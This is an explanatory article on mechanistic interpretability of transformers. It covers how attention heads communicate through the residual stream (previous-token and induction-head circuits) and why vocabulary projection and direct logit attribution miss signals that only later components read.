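# Signals that transformer components write for later attention and that vocabulary projection cannot read

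## What does it mean for one component to write a signal that only later components read?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns, at each position, one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token. The model computes the logits by passing the input through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 that is still a standard test subject, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

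A quick way to study what a single attention head contributes is to translate its output into vocabulary tokens. This works well for a head that raises the score of "Mary" when the next word should be "Mary", but badly for a head whose output matters only because a later head uses it, for example to determine which earlier word it attends to.

### The residual stream

At each token position the model keeps one vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, which researchers call the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out what follows from this design, using toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and later work has largely kept their vocabulary. A component writes to the stream by adding a vector to it. It reads from the stream by taking a linear projection of it as input. The stream does no processing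 of its own, so its content at position $i$ before any given layer is an exact sum, in the notation of Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*:

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ is a vector for the position itself (GPT-2 has one, but many newer models do not), and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ writes at that position. The sum runs over all components in earlier layers.

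A signal written to the residual stream stays there until another component adds a vector that cancels it. A head in layer 2 can therefore pass information to a head in layer 9 without the layers between relaying it. Each component reads only certain directions and is unaffected by what is written in the rest. A GPT-2 head reads and writes in at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide streams, the token embeddings and the final output matrix mostly use a fairly small share of the dimensions. That leaves many dimensions for signals that have little to do with the next token.

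### Where a head looks and what it writes

An attention head does two separable jobs, and each has its own matrix. The QK matrix, $W_{QK}$, scores how much position $i$ should attend to each position $j$ at or before it:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

Real models also divide this score by a constant. The side from $x_i$ is the query and the side from $x_j$ is the key. Softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, so a score matters only relative to the other scores for that position. The head then adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the stream at position $i$, where the OV matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head takes from the attended positions and in which directions it writes the result.

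After the last layer the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, reads the stream and produces the logits, $W_U x_i$.

These formulas leave out two complications. Models normalise the stream before each read, but Elhage and colleagues showed that everything in this step except one scaling factor per vector can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Rotary position embedding, which Pythia and many newer models use, rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so the plain product above no longer gives the score. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) handles this by applying the rotation to the stream vectors first, so each head keeps a single QK matrix.

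Only attention moves information between positions. A write at an earlier position $j$ can therefore affect the logits at position $i$ only if some later head carries it forward from $j$ or uses it to compute attention weights.

### Three ways into a later head

Take one earlier head as the writer and one later head as the reader. Let $w_i$ be the writer's contribution to the stream at position $i$ and $r_i$ everything else there, so that $x_i = r_i + w_i$. Putting this into the reader's attention score and multiplying out gives four terms:

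$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j + r_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j + w_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j + w_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j$$

- $r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j$ does not involve the writer at all.
- $r_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j$ is K-composition: the write sits at the attended position and enters the reader's key.
- $w_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j$ is Q-composition: the write sits at the attending position and enters the reader's query.
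- $w_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j$ has the writer on both sides.

The expansion is exact, and all four terms are present at once. Wang proves that the normalised strength of the both-sides term cannot exceed that of either one-sided connection, so the term does not need a separate name. Across all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, this strength was never more than 0.35 times that of the weaker one-sided connection.

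V-composition acts through the reader's OV matrix, not through the attention score. Since $W_{OV}\, x_j = W_{OV}\, r_j + W_{OV}\, w_j$, the vector that the reader moves from position $j$ includes a transformed copy of the write $w_j$. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads linked in this way behave like one "virtual" head, whose attention pattern and OV matrix are the products of the originals. Q- and K-composition change where the reader attends, so they do not reduce to a virtual head in this way.

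*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) gives an example of each kind of composition from GPT-2 small. Two come from a task in which the model must continue "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One head detects that "John" has occurred before and writes a signal that enters the values of inhibition heads (V-composition). The inhibition heads then write a signal at the last position. This signal enters the queries of mover heads, which copy the name they attend to into the output, and reduces their attention to "John" (Q-composition). The K-composition example is the previous-token head, whose signal lets an induction head find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

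A made-up example with three dimensions shows how a write can change a later head's attention without directly affecting the output logits. Suppose $W_U$ ignores the third dimension, and an earlier component adds $(0, 0, 2)$ at position $j$. Applying $W_U$ to this write gives zero for every token. Suppose also that the later head's QK matrix has one non-zero entry, equal to 1, which multiplies the first coordinate of $x_i$ by the third coordinate of $x_j$. Let $x_i$ be $(1, 0, 0)$, and let the head choose between $j$ and one other position whose third coordinate is zero. Before the write, both scores are 0 and attention splits evenly. Afterward, the scores are 2 and 0, so $j$ gets 88% of the attention and the head copies information from it at nearly twice the strength.

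### What vocabulary projection and direct logit attribution compute

Vocabulary projection multiplies an internal vector by $W_U$ and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes how it is applied to the residual stream, the outputs of single heads, neurons and learned features. According to the survey, the method's main assumption is that the vector is in the same space as the output vocabulary.

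The logit lens applies vocabulary projection to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. On the largest GPT-2 it often gave sensible half-formed guesses, such as "million" after "model with 175". nostalgebraist cautioned that the activations probably held other information that logits over tokens would not reveal, and one of the post's examples supports this. Given a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens shows the word at that position only in the very last layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it.

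Direct logit attribution measures how much each component contributes to one particular logit. Let $u_y$ be the row of $W_U$ for token $y$. Because the final stream is a sum, the logit is also a sum, $\sum_c u_y^\top \Delta_c(i)$ plus the embedding terms. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) further splits each head's contribution by attended position. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) includes the final normalisation, which only divides every term by the same number, so the decomposition still holds.

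The arithmetic is sound, but the result can mislead when it is taken as a measure of what a component is for. Both methods score a write by its direct effect on the logits, so a component that works by changing a later component's behaviour gets little or no credit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) states this as a limit of its own attribution method and gives some idea of how much credit can differ from causal importance. In the model it tested, the later half of the layers received about twice the direct credit of the earlier half, but removing the 16 top-ranked components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

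The in-context learning study found the same thing in Qwen and SmolLM3 models, on prompts that teach a labelling task by example. The answer comes from heads that gather the labels from the examples, but these heads write little of it themselves. Copier heads in the last six layers read what these heads collect and write the logits, so direct accounting attributes the answer to the copiers. A better projection would fix only part of this problem. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that when later attention heads amplify or cancel a write, a learned linear correction could in principle recover the effect. But when an MLP has to transform the write before it points towards the answer, no linear readout of the earlier stream will find it.

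### Signals smaller than a head

A head's whole output is usually too coarse a unit, and singular value decomposition gives a finer one. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, $W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, a_k b_k^\top$, each with one input direction $b_k$, one output direction $a_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$. A QK or OV matrix in GPT-2 small is 768 by 768 but has at most 64 pieces. In a QK matrix, each piece pairs a query-side direction with a key-side direction and adds $\sigma_k (x_i^\top a_k)(b_k^\top x_j)$ to the attention score.

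Real signals are often about this small. Merullo and colleagues traced their Q- and V-composition examples to subspaces of one or two dimensions, but could not do the same for K-composition. Franco and colleagues examined the signals behind individual attention decisions in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and found that most used a single direction of the reading head's QK matrix. Removing some of these signals often had a measurable effect on the John-and-Mary task, even though the residual stream barely changed (the cosine similarity before and after was close to 0.99).

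### Two tests

A channel is a subspace of the residual stream that one component writes to and a later one reads from. It has no token-space analogue if changing the signal changes the model's behaviour through later reads and projecting the signal onto the vocabulary does not reveal what the signal carries.

The hardest part of the causal test is showing that a write acts through later reads. Deleting the write from the stream also removes its direct effect on the logits, so a change in behaviour after deletion doesn't show which route the effect took. A cleaner experiment changes only what the later component reads. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". They took the features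 that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle and suppressed them only inside the QK computation of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names instead. The features' direct path to the logits was intact, so the effect must have come through attention. The intervention had to cover roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when a few stop attending. This is good evidence that the features meet the causal test, but it doesn't show whether a vocabulary projection would have revealed them.

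The legibility test is less conclusive than the causal test because someone has to judge whether a list of tokens conveys the signal's content, and a list that looks random to one person may show a pattern to another. Failing to find a meaning is also weaker evidence than finding one. The test is still needed because many signals that work through later heads are legible, such as a name that one head writes and another copies. The causal test is needed too, since a direction that no component uses will also project to tokens that look random.

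Three different situations can lie behind an unhelpful token list.

A write may have **no direct effect** on the prediction because $W_U$ maps it to nearly zero, or because it raises every logit by the same amount, which softmax cancels. The projection still returns ten top tokens, because any set of scores has a highest ten. A write at an earlier position also has no direct effect on a prediction at a later one, whatever tokens it projects to.

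An inhibition head writes at the position where the model makes its prediction, so $W_U$ reads that write too, and some logits change. Direct logit attribution measures this direct effect. But if the head influences the answer through the mover heads' queries, the direct effect is incidental, and the model would still avoid "John" if we cancelled it.

A signal can represent a token in directions that $W_U$ does not use for that token. Nostalgebraist noted in 2020 that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the logit lens would stop working. Something like this may happen in practice. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features may be represented differently from layer to layer even where the lens seems to work. The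 paper's remedy is to train a translation for each layer and apply it before the unembedding.

A translation of that sort might make a signal like "the token before me was Aunt" readable, because its content includes a token, but it cannot help with "do not copy the first name". Both signals can pass the two tests, so the phrase "no token-space analogue" is a little imprecise. Strictly, it applies only to signals whose content is not a token at all.

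### Why a direction alone is not a channel

Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A direction therefore gets its meaning only from the components that write and read along it, and the same write may change one head's attention but have no effect on another's. Franco and colleagues account for this by using one component's write, along one singular direction, into one particular head as their unit of analysis.

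Wang likewise treats every channel as a writer–reader pair, with $W_U$ as the last reader. On that view, vocabulary projection examines only one of the many channels a component may have, the one that ends at the output. For the other channels, matching weights show only that a reader could pick up what a writer sends. Wang says explicitly that they do not show that the pair communicates on any actual text.

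## How does a previous-token head tell an induction head where to look?

Suppose "Mr Dursley" appears in a text and "Mr" appears again a few sentences later. "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word. To get it from the context, the model has to find the word that came after the first "Mr". A head that only compares words would match the second "Mr" to the first, attend there and copy "Mr". It needs to attend one position later, to "Dursley", but the embedding of "Dursley" contains nothing about the word before it.

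A previous-token head adds the missing information. If we treat each word as one token, the circuit has three steps:

1. At "Dursley", the previous-token head attends one position back and writes an encoded copy of "Mr" to the residual stream. The write amounts to "the previous token was Mr".
2. At the second "Mr", an induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token. Its QK matrix compares this query with the previous-token signals in the keys, and the position of "Dursley" gets the highest score.
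3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "Dursley" to the second "Mr", where it raises the logit of "Dursley".

The previous-token head writes a signal like this at every position, whether or not the text later repeats. Each signal affects the prediction through this circuit only if a later query matches it.

### The text A B A in four dimensions

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with A embedded as $(1,0,0,0)$ and B as $(0,1,0,0)$. The first head attends to the preceding position and moves the first two coordinates it finds there into coordinates 3 and 4. Position 1 has no predecessor, so let the head write nothing there. In blocks of two, the second head's QK matrix and the unembedding are

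$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_U = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The QK matrix compares the token at the query position with the token just before the key position, while $W_U$ does not use the previous token. For the last position, the score is $s_{3j} = x_{3,1}\,x_{j,3} + x_{3,2}\,x_{j,4}$, where $x_{i,k}$ is coordinate $k$ of the vector at position $i$.

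| Position | Token | First head's write | Stream after the write | Score from position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | A | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Softmax turns the scores 0, 1, 0 into attention weights of 21%, 58% and 21%. Multiplying $W_{QK}$ by 5 raises the weight on B to 99%.

Projecting the write at B onto the vocabulary gives $W_U\,(0,0,1,0)^\top = (0,0)$, so it adds nothing directly to either token's logit, but the prediction depends on it. If the second head copies the first two coordinates with strength 2 and we keep the sharper attention, the final logits at position 3 are about 1.03 for A and 1.97 for B, so the model predicts B. Most of A's logit comes from the embedding of the current token, which $W_U$ also projects. If we delete the write at position 2, all three attention scores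 become 0, attention spreads evenly, and the logits become 2.33 for A and 0.67 for B, so the model predicts A instead.

### How the circuit came to light

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in a two-layer attention-only model. They multiplied out the weights of pairs of heads and saw that several second-layer heads read, through their keys, from a first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token. They initially reported no other significant composition because of a software bug that affected one diagram. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the same mechanism, since a key with information about several preceding tokens lets a head match longer phrases.

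The behavioural test used a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token.

Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. Following the path from the token embeddings through the previous-token head into an induction head's QK matrix gives a table of scores for every pair of tokens. If the circuit matches equal tokens, this table should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly mean that tokens score highly with themselves. The table from attended token to output logit should have them too if the head copies. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but the check could still have failed because strong composition can have either sign.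 They treat the eigenvalues as a summary rather than proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

Methods other than vocabulary projection can also overlook the previous-token head. Once an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, small changes to the key barely change the attention weight. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradient-based attribution could then assign little importance to "Mr", the token that let the induction head find "Dursley".

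### Evidence from training and from removing heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied the question in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They could not read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the attended token's logit (copying).

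A head can meet the definition of an induction head without reading from a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second route, which relies on position vectors. At the second "Mr", a head in an earlier layer attends to the first "Mr" and copies its position, rather than its token, into the residual stream. The induction head reads that position into its query (Q-composition), shifts it forward by one, and attends there. This route works only in models that add position vectors to the residual stream, so models with rotary position embedding can't use it.

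The team then followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using context. Before it, loss was less than 0.15 nats lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th (a nat is a unit of log-probability). The gap grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, developed no induction heads and little of this ability. Changes in the predictions of individual words were also consistent with induction. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model got better at completing repeats of "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because it now predicted the "D" of "Dursley" after "Mrs".

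The timing is suggestive, but Olsson and colleagues name a plausible confound: models may be learning at that moment to compose heads in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. They therefore also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key just before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

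Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This gives the key at "Dursley" some information about "Mr" without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in context use, and deeper models showed it earlier than before. This result is the paper's most direct evidence about the previous-token signal, because the change supplied the information that signal is supposed to carry.

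Removing heads from trained models gave the strongest evidence that induction heads matter. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the improvement from context. The researchers considered the same experiment only suggestive in small models with MLPs, where attention and MLP layers can interact, and they had no such results for their full-scale models.

### Why the signal has a code of its own

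The four-dimensional example puts the previous token in separate coordinates by design, but a trained model has to learn a similar separation. If the previous-token head copied the embedding of "Mr" unchanged, the stream at "Dursley" would contain "Dursley" plus "Mr", and the stream at the first "Mr" would contain "Mr" plus whatever came before it. A query for "Mr" would then match both positions equally well. In a model that uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the unchanged copy would also raise the logit of "Mr" right after "Dursley".

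Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, showed that a random matrix is enough to avoid this. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. If $e_a$ is the embedding of token $a$ and $W_{OV}$ is a random matrix, then $W_{OV}\,e_a$ (a "remapped embedding") is nearly perpendicular to $e_a$ and to all the other embeddings. The induction head can recognise these remapped vectors if its QK matrix stores a list of pairs, one for each token:

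$$W_{QK} = \sum_k e_k\,(W_{OV}\,e_k)^\top$$

This is an associative memory, a matrix that returns a high score for each pair of vectors stored in it. Suppose the text contains $a$ then $b$, and $a$ has just appeared again. The query contains $e_a$, which selects the pair for $a$. At $b$ the stream contains $e_b + W_{OV}\,e_a$, and the score is close to 1. At the earlier $a$ the stream contains $e_a$ plus the remapped version of some other token, and the score is close to 0, so the two positions no longer tie.

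The training data came from a character-level model of Shakespeare with 65 characters. Within a sequence, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same output character, but that character changed between sequences, so a model could learn the pairing only from context. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted these outputs with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. With constant triggers, the induction head responded only to those characters, which fits the idea that the QK matrix stores a list of them.

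Bietti and colleagues also trained a simplified model with 128 dimensions, freezing the embeddings and the previous-token head's OV matrix at their random starting values. Training still produced the circuit, and accuracy was close to perfect. The parts formed in the reverse of the order in which the model uses them. The induction head's output matrix had to form first, and it could learn the right associations while attention was still nearly uniform because the correct answer always occurs earlier in the sequence. The induction head's matching formed next, and the previous-token attention formed last. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps in this order are enough to learn the circuit.

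Because the code was frozen, the experiment shows that a later head can learn to use an arbitrary code, but not whether a model free to choose its code would pick a separate one.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, left the weights free. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs on sequences of 64 tokens, each with a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens. They then tested it on longer segments and a different mix of tokens. For about 2,000 steps the model learned mostly which tokens were common. Then its error on the new kind of text dropped sharply, and at the same moment the product $W_{QK}W_{OV}$, made from the second head's QK matrix and the first head's OV matrix, became close to a multiple of the identity plus noise. If $W_{QK}W_{OV} \approx \lambda I$, then

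$$x^\top W_{QK}\,(W_{OV}\,y) \approx \lambda\, x^\top y$$

and the score is high when the current token $x$ equals the previous token $y$ stored at the attended position. In effect, one matrix encodes the token and the other decodes it. Any code will do as long as the two matrices share it, and nothing in the arrangement requires $W_U$ to read it.

The model learned this general matching rule only when its training data was varied. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a pool of fewer than 740 patterns, the model did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps and could memorise the patterns instead.

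They say they can't explain why the two matrices come to match during training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) partly explain this for a minimal task and a modified transformer. They prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the model's parameters, and they observe that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head's emergence. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. Given these studies, it is unsurprising that the previous token gets a code that $W_U$ doesn't read, but I wouldn't call that a proof that training must produce one in a full language model.

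### A bridge that several heads share

A real model has many previous-token and induction heads, and each pair could in principle have a private code. Song and colleagues propose that they share one. Their "common bridge representation hypothesis" holds that, for a task that needs composition, there is a low-dimensional subspace $\mathcal{V}$ which the relevant earlier heads write to and the relevant later heads read from. In the ideal case,

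$$\mathcal{V} = \mathrm{span}(W_{OV,j}) = \mathrm{span}(W_{QK,k}^\top)$$

for every earlier head $j$ and later head $k$ in the circuit.

Experiments in GPT-2 and larger open models tested for a shared code by swapping matrices between heads. After screening, each model had on average nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads. Shuffling the QK matrices among the induction heads lowered the probability of correct copying only mildly, while replacing them with QK matrices from random other heads lowered it a lot. Doing the same with the OV matrices of the previous-token heads gave similar results. If each pair of heads used a private code, shuffling should have disrupted copying, so the mild drop is good evidence for a shared one. Removing the shared subspace from attention also badly damaged copying.

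For GPT-2, Song and colleagues used a bridge of 50 dimensions, far more than the one or two dimensions of the signals that Merullo and colleagues found. A previous-token signal plausibly needs more dimensions because it has to distinguish tens of thousands of possible tokens, whereas a yes-or-no signal fits in one direction. That may be why Merullo and colleagues could not narrow their K-composition example down to so few dimensions.

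### Does the circuit hold up in larger models?

Induction heads matter in models far larger than those where researchers first found them. Song and colleagues removed the 250 highest-scoring induction heads from Llama2-70B, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 59% to 1%. Removing 250 random heads lowered it only to 50%. Llama3-70B was more robust. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 51%, and removing only the top 100 induction heads did not lower it.

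The effect also depends on whether the model can reach the answer another way. In models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, removing 50 induction heads hardly affected accuracy on ordinary versions of the John-and-Mary task, but lowered it significantly when the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary symbols, which a model can't handle from memory. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar dependence on induction heads in a task with artificial token sequences. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect in any of the three models.

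All of these experiments remove the induction heads, which read the signal. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested the heads that write it by removing eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models and measuring how often the top prediction was correct on artificial induction sequences.

| Model | Before removal | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
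| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The effect is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. The models almost never got the answer right even before heads were removed, so performance had little room to fall, and in OLMoE removing random heads caused most of the same drop. Removing whole heads also doesn't isolate their effect through the induction heads' keys.

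The basic circuit also seems to come in several versions within one model. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that induction heads which look redundant specialise, some in matching a long stretch of preceding text and others in matching a short one. A long match needs more than the identity of one previous token. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, the two-head circuit is sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model, but the mechanism is more complex in models with more layers and MLPs. The two-head circuit is a well-tested account of small models, but in large ones it is probably one component of a larger mechanism.

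### What the induction head itself writes

The previous-token head's write affects the induction head's keys, so the natural test is whether it raises the right attention score. The induction head's own write usually goes straight to the output, so we can read it by applying $W_U$, which returns B in the A B A example. Elhage and colleagues found the same copying in a trained model, where they measured positive eigenvalues for the map from attended token to logit.

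*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) applies this division to masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using context on both sides. To find where an induction head attends, the paper splits the attention score into contributions from earlier components to the query and the key, without using the unembedding. To find what the head copies, it passes token embeddings through the OV matrix and then the unembedding, which gives a map from attended tokens to output tokens.

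Some induction heads don't fit this picture. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 7 that helps translate between English, French and German. On repeated random tokens it counts as an induction head, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. When it attends to the matching word in another language, it doesn't always directly raise the logit of the translation, although on balance it contributes to the right answer. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. They did not test this, but a head in such an early layer could plausibly write a signal that other components still have to turn into a word. Similarly, inhibition heads read the output of the head that detects the repeated name in the John-and-Mary task.

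## Why does projecting such a signal onto the vocabulary give noise?

In the A B A example, the write at B projected to exactly zero, but signals in trained models generally don't. Projecting a previous-token signal in GPT-2 small gives a score for each of the 50,257 tokens, and the highest-scoring tokens typically look unrelated to each other and to the text. To judge such a list, we need to know what scores a direction unrelated to the vocabulary would give.

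### What chance produces

Suppose a vector $v$ of length 1 points in a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that one token's vector lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two vectors is the first coordinate of $v$. The 768 squared coordinates of $v$ sum to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each squared coordinate averages 1/768. The first coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$.

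Most cosines are tiny, but a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives chance many attempts. In this many dimensions the cosines follow a normal distribution closely, so the largest should lie near the value that one token in 50,257 exceeds:

$$50{,}257 \times P(Z > z) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; z \approx 4.1, \qquad 4.1 \times 0.036 \approx 0.15$$

The tenth-largest cosine is about 0.13. A meaningless direction therefore returns ten tokens that all score about four times the typical value, and the first scores only slightly higher than the tenth.

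The square of a cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the token's direction, so a cosine of 0.15 corresponds to a share of about 2%. In GPT-2 small, a token that makes up less than that share of a write can be indistinguishable from chance matches. The limit is lower in wider models, and would be about 0.4% with the same vocabulary and a width of 4,096.

The estimate of the maximum, unlike that of the standard deviation, assumes that the token vectors spread evenly in all directions, so that their cosines with $v$ are close to independent. Real unembeddings violate this assumption because related tokens have similar vectors, so their cosines with $v$ rise and fall together. This lowers the expected maximum. It also makes a random direction sometimes return "walk", "walked" and "walking" and appear to have a meaning. Token vectors also differ in length, and the projection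 ranks tokens by dot product, so tokens with long vectors reach the top more often than they would if ranked by cosine.

A model's writes aren't random directions either, so a fairer baseline uses many random vectors with the same overall statistics as real writes, projected through the model's actual $W_U$. We can then check whether the write's token list stands out from theirs.

### Information that the top tokens don't show

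Some signals, like the previous-token signal, encode a token in a form that $W_U$ doesn't read. *Through the Looking Glass* compared what components in the middle of a 12-layer model with GPT-2 small's architecture write with what later components read. When it scored the writes through the unembedding and the reads in the code of the reader's layer, their correlation was −0.02, as if the components were unconnected. It then built a table of each token's average vector at each layer by substituting the token into many texts. With both writes and reads scored in the code of the reader's layer, the correlation rose to 0.28, and the links beat random controls in 76% of cases. This correlation is still modest, so the table probably captures only part of what passes between the components, but the original result of no connection came from the choice of code.

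The gain of $W_U$ matters too. If we decompose the unembedding as $W_U = \sum_k \sigma_k\, a_k b_k^\top$, the logits that a write $v$ produces are

$$W_U v = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(b_k^\top v)\,a_k$$

so a direction with a small singular value $\sigma_k$ barely affects the list. Suppose 99% of a write's squared length lies along a direction with a gain of 1, and the remaining 1% along a direction with a gain of 50. The small part then contributes about five times as much to the logits as the large part, and the top tokens describe the 1%. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), which analyses the output matrix on its own, points out that the rate at which its singular values fall determines how many independent directions for choosing tokens a model effectively has. The dark subspace consists of the directions where the gain is lowest, and some components appear to use it for signals to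 later attention.

A list can also be unhelpful because the signal moves many logits at once. Writing $\bar u$ for the average token vector, we can split any token's logit into two parts:

$$u_t^\top v = \bar u^\top v + (u_t - \bar u)^\top v$$

The term $\bar u^\top v$ is the same for every token, so it changes neither the ranking nor the probabilities after softmax. If a write lies mostly along $\bar u$, the small remainder determines the top ten tokens. A milder version of the problem arises when a signal slightly raises the logits of thousands of tokens, such as all possible nouns. No ten tokens would represent such a signal well, even though it affects the output.

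Low gain and broad shifts make a signal hard to read, but they don't necessarily remove it from the logits. If all 768 singular values of $W_U$ are above zero, the 50,257 logits determine the original 768 numbers exactly. We lose the information only when we keep the ten tokens with the highest logits and discard the rest.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models that accept images whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and required a one-word answer. The two top logits, for "Yes" and "No", mostly carried information that affected the answer. But simple classifiers trained on a larger set of the final logits could reliably recover the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned and which could not be read from the names of the top tokens.

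### When later heads erase a write

The problem can also run the other way. A write can point clearly at particular tokens and have almost no effect on them, because later components remove it before it reaches the output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a small GPT-2-style model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They tracked how much of a write $b$ remains in a later stream vector $a$ with the projection ratio

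$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the write is fully present, and 0 means that it is gone.

For head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2), the ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1, then dropped close to 0 at the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to L0H2, and in the median case they remove about 91% of its output. To test whether these heads respond to L0H2 or just happen to write in the opposite direction, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the values that the heads read. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the heads read L0H2's output through V-composition and add a negative copy of it.

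Direct logit attribution treats a head's output and the later removal of that output as two separate contributions to the answer. Over 30 training texts, the scores for L0H2 and for the heads that erase its output had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

The researchers then looked for prompts on which this would mislead someone. They picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output and wrote a prompt for each that made the token the natural next word. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and L0H2 gets a high attribution score for raising "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, the score stayed about the same. If the head had been working out the answer from the prompt, the score would have dropped.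 The scores of other high-scoring heads did change a great deal under the same test.

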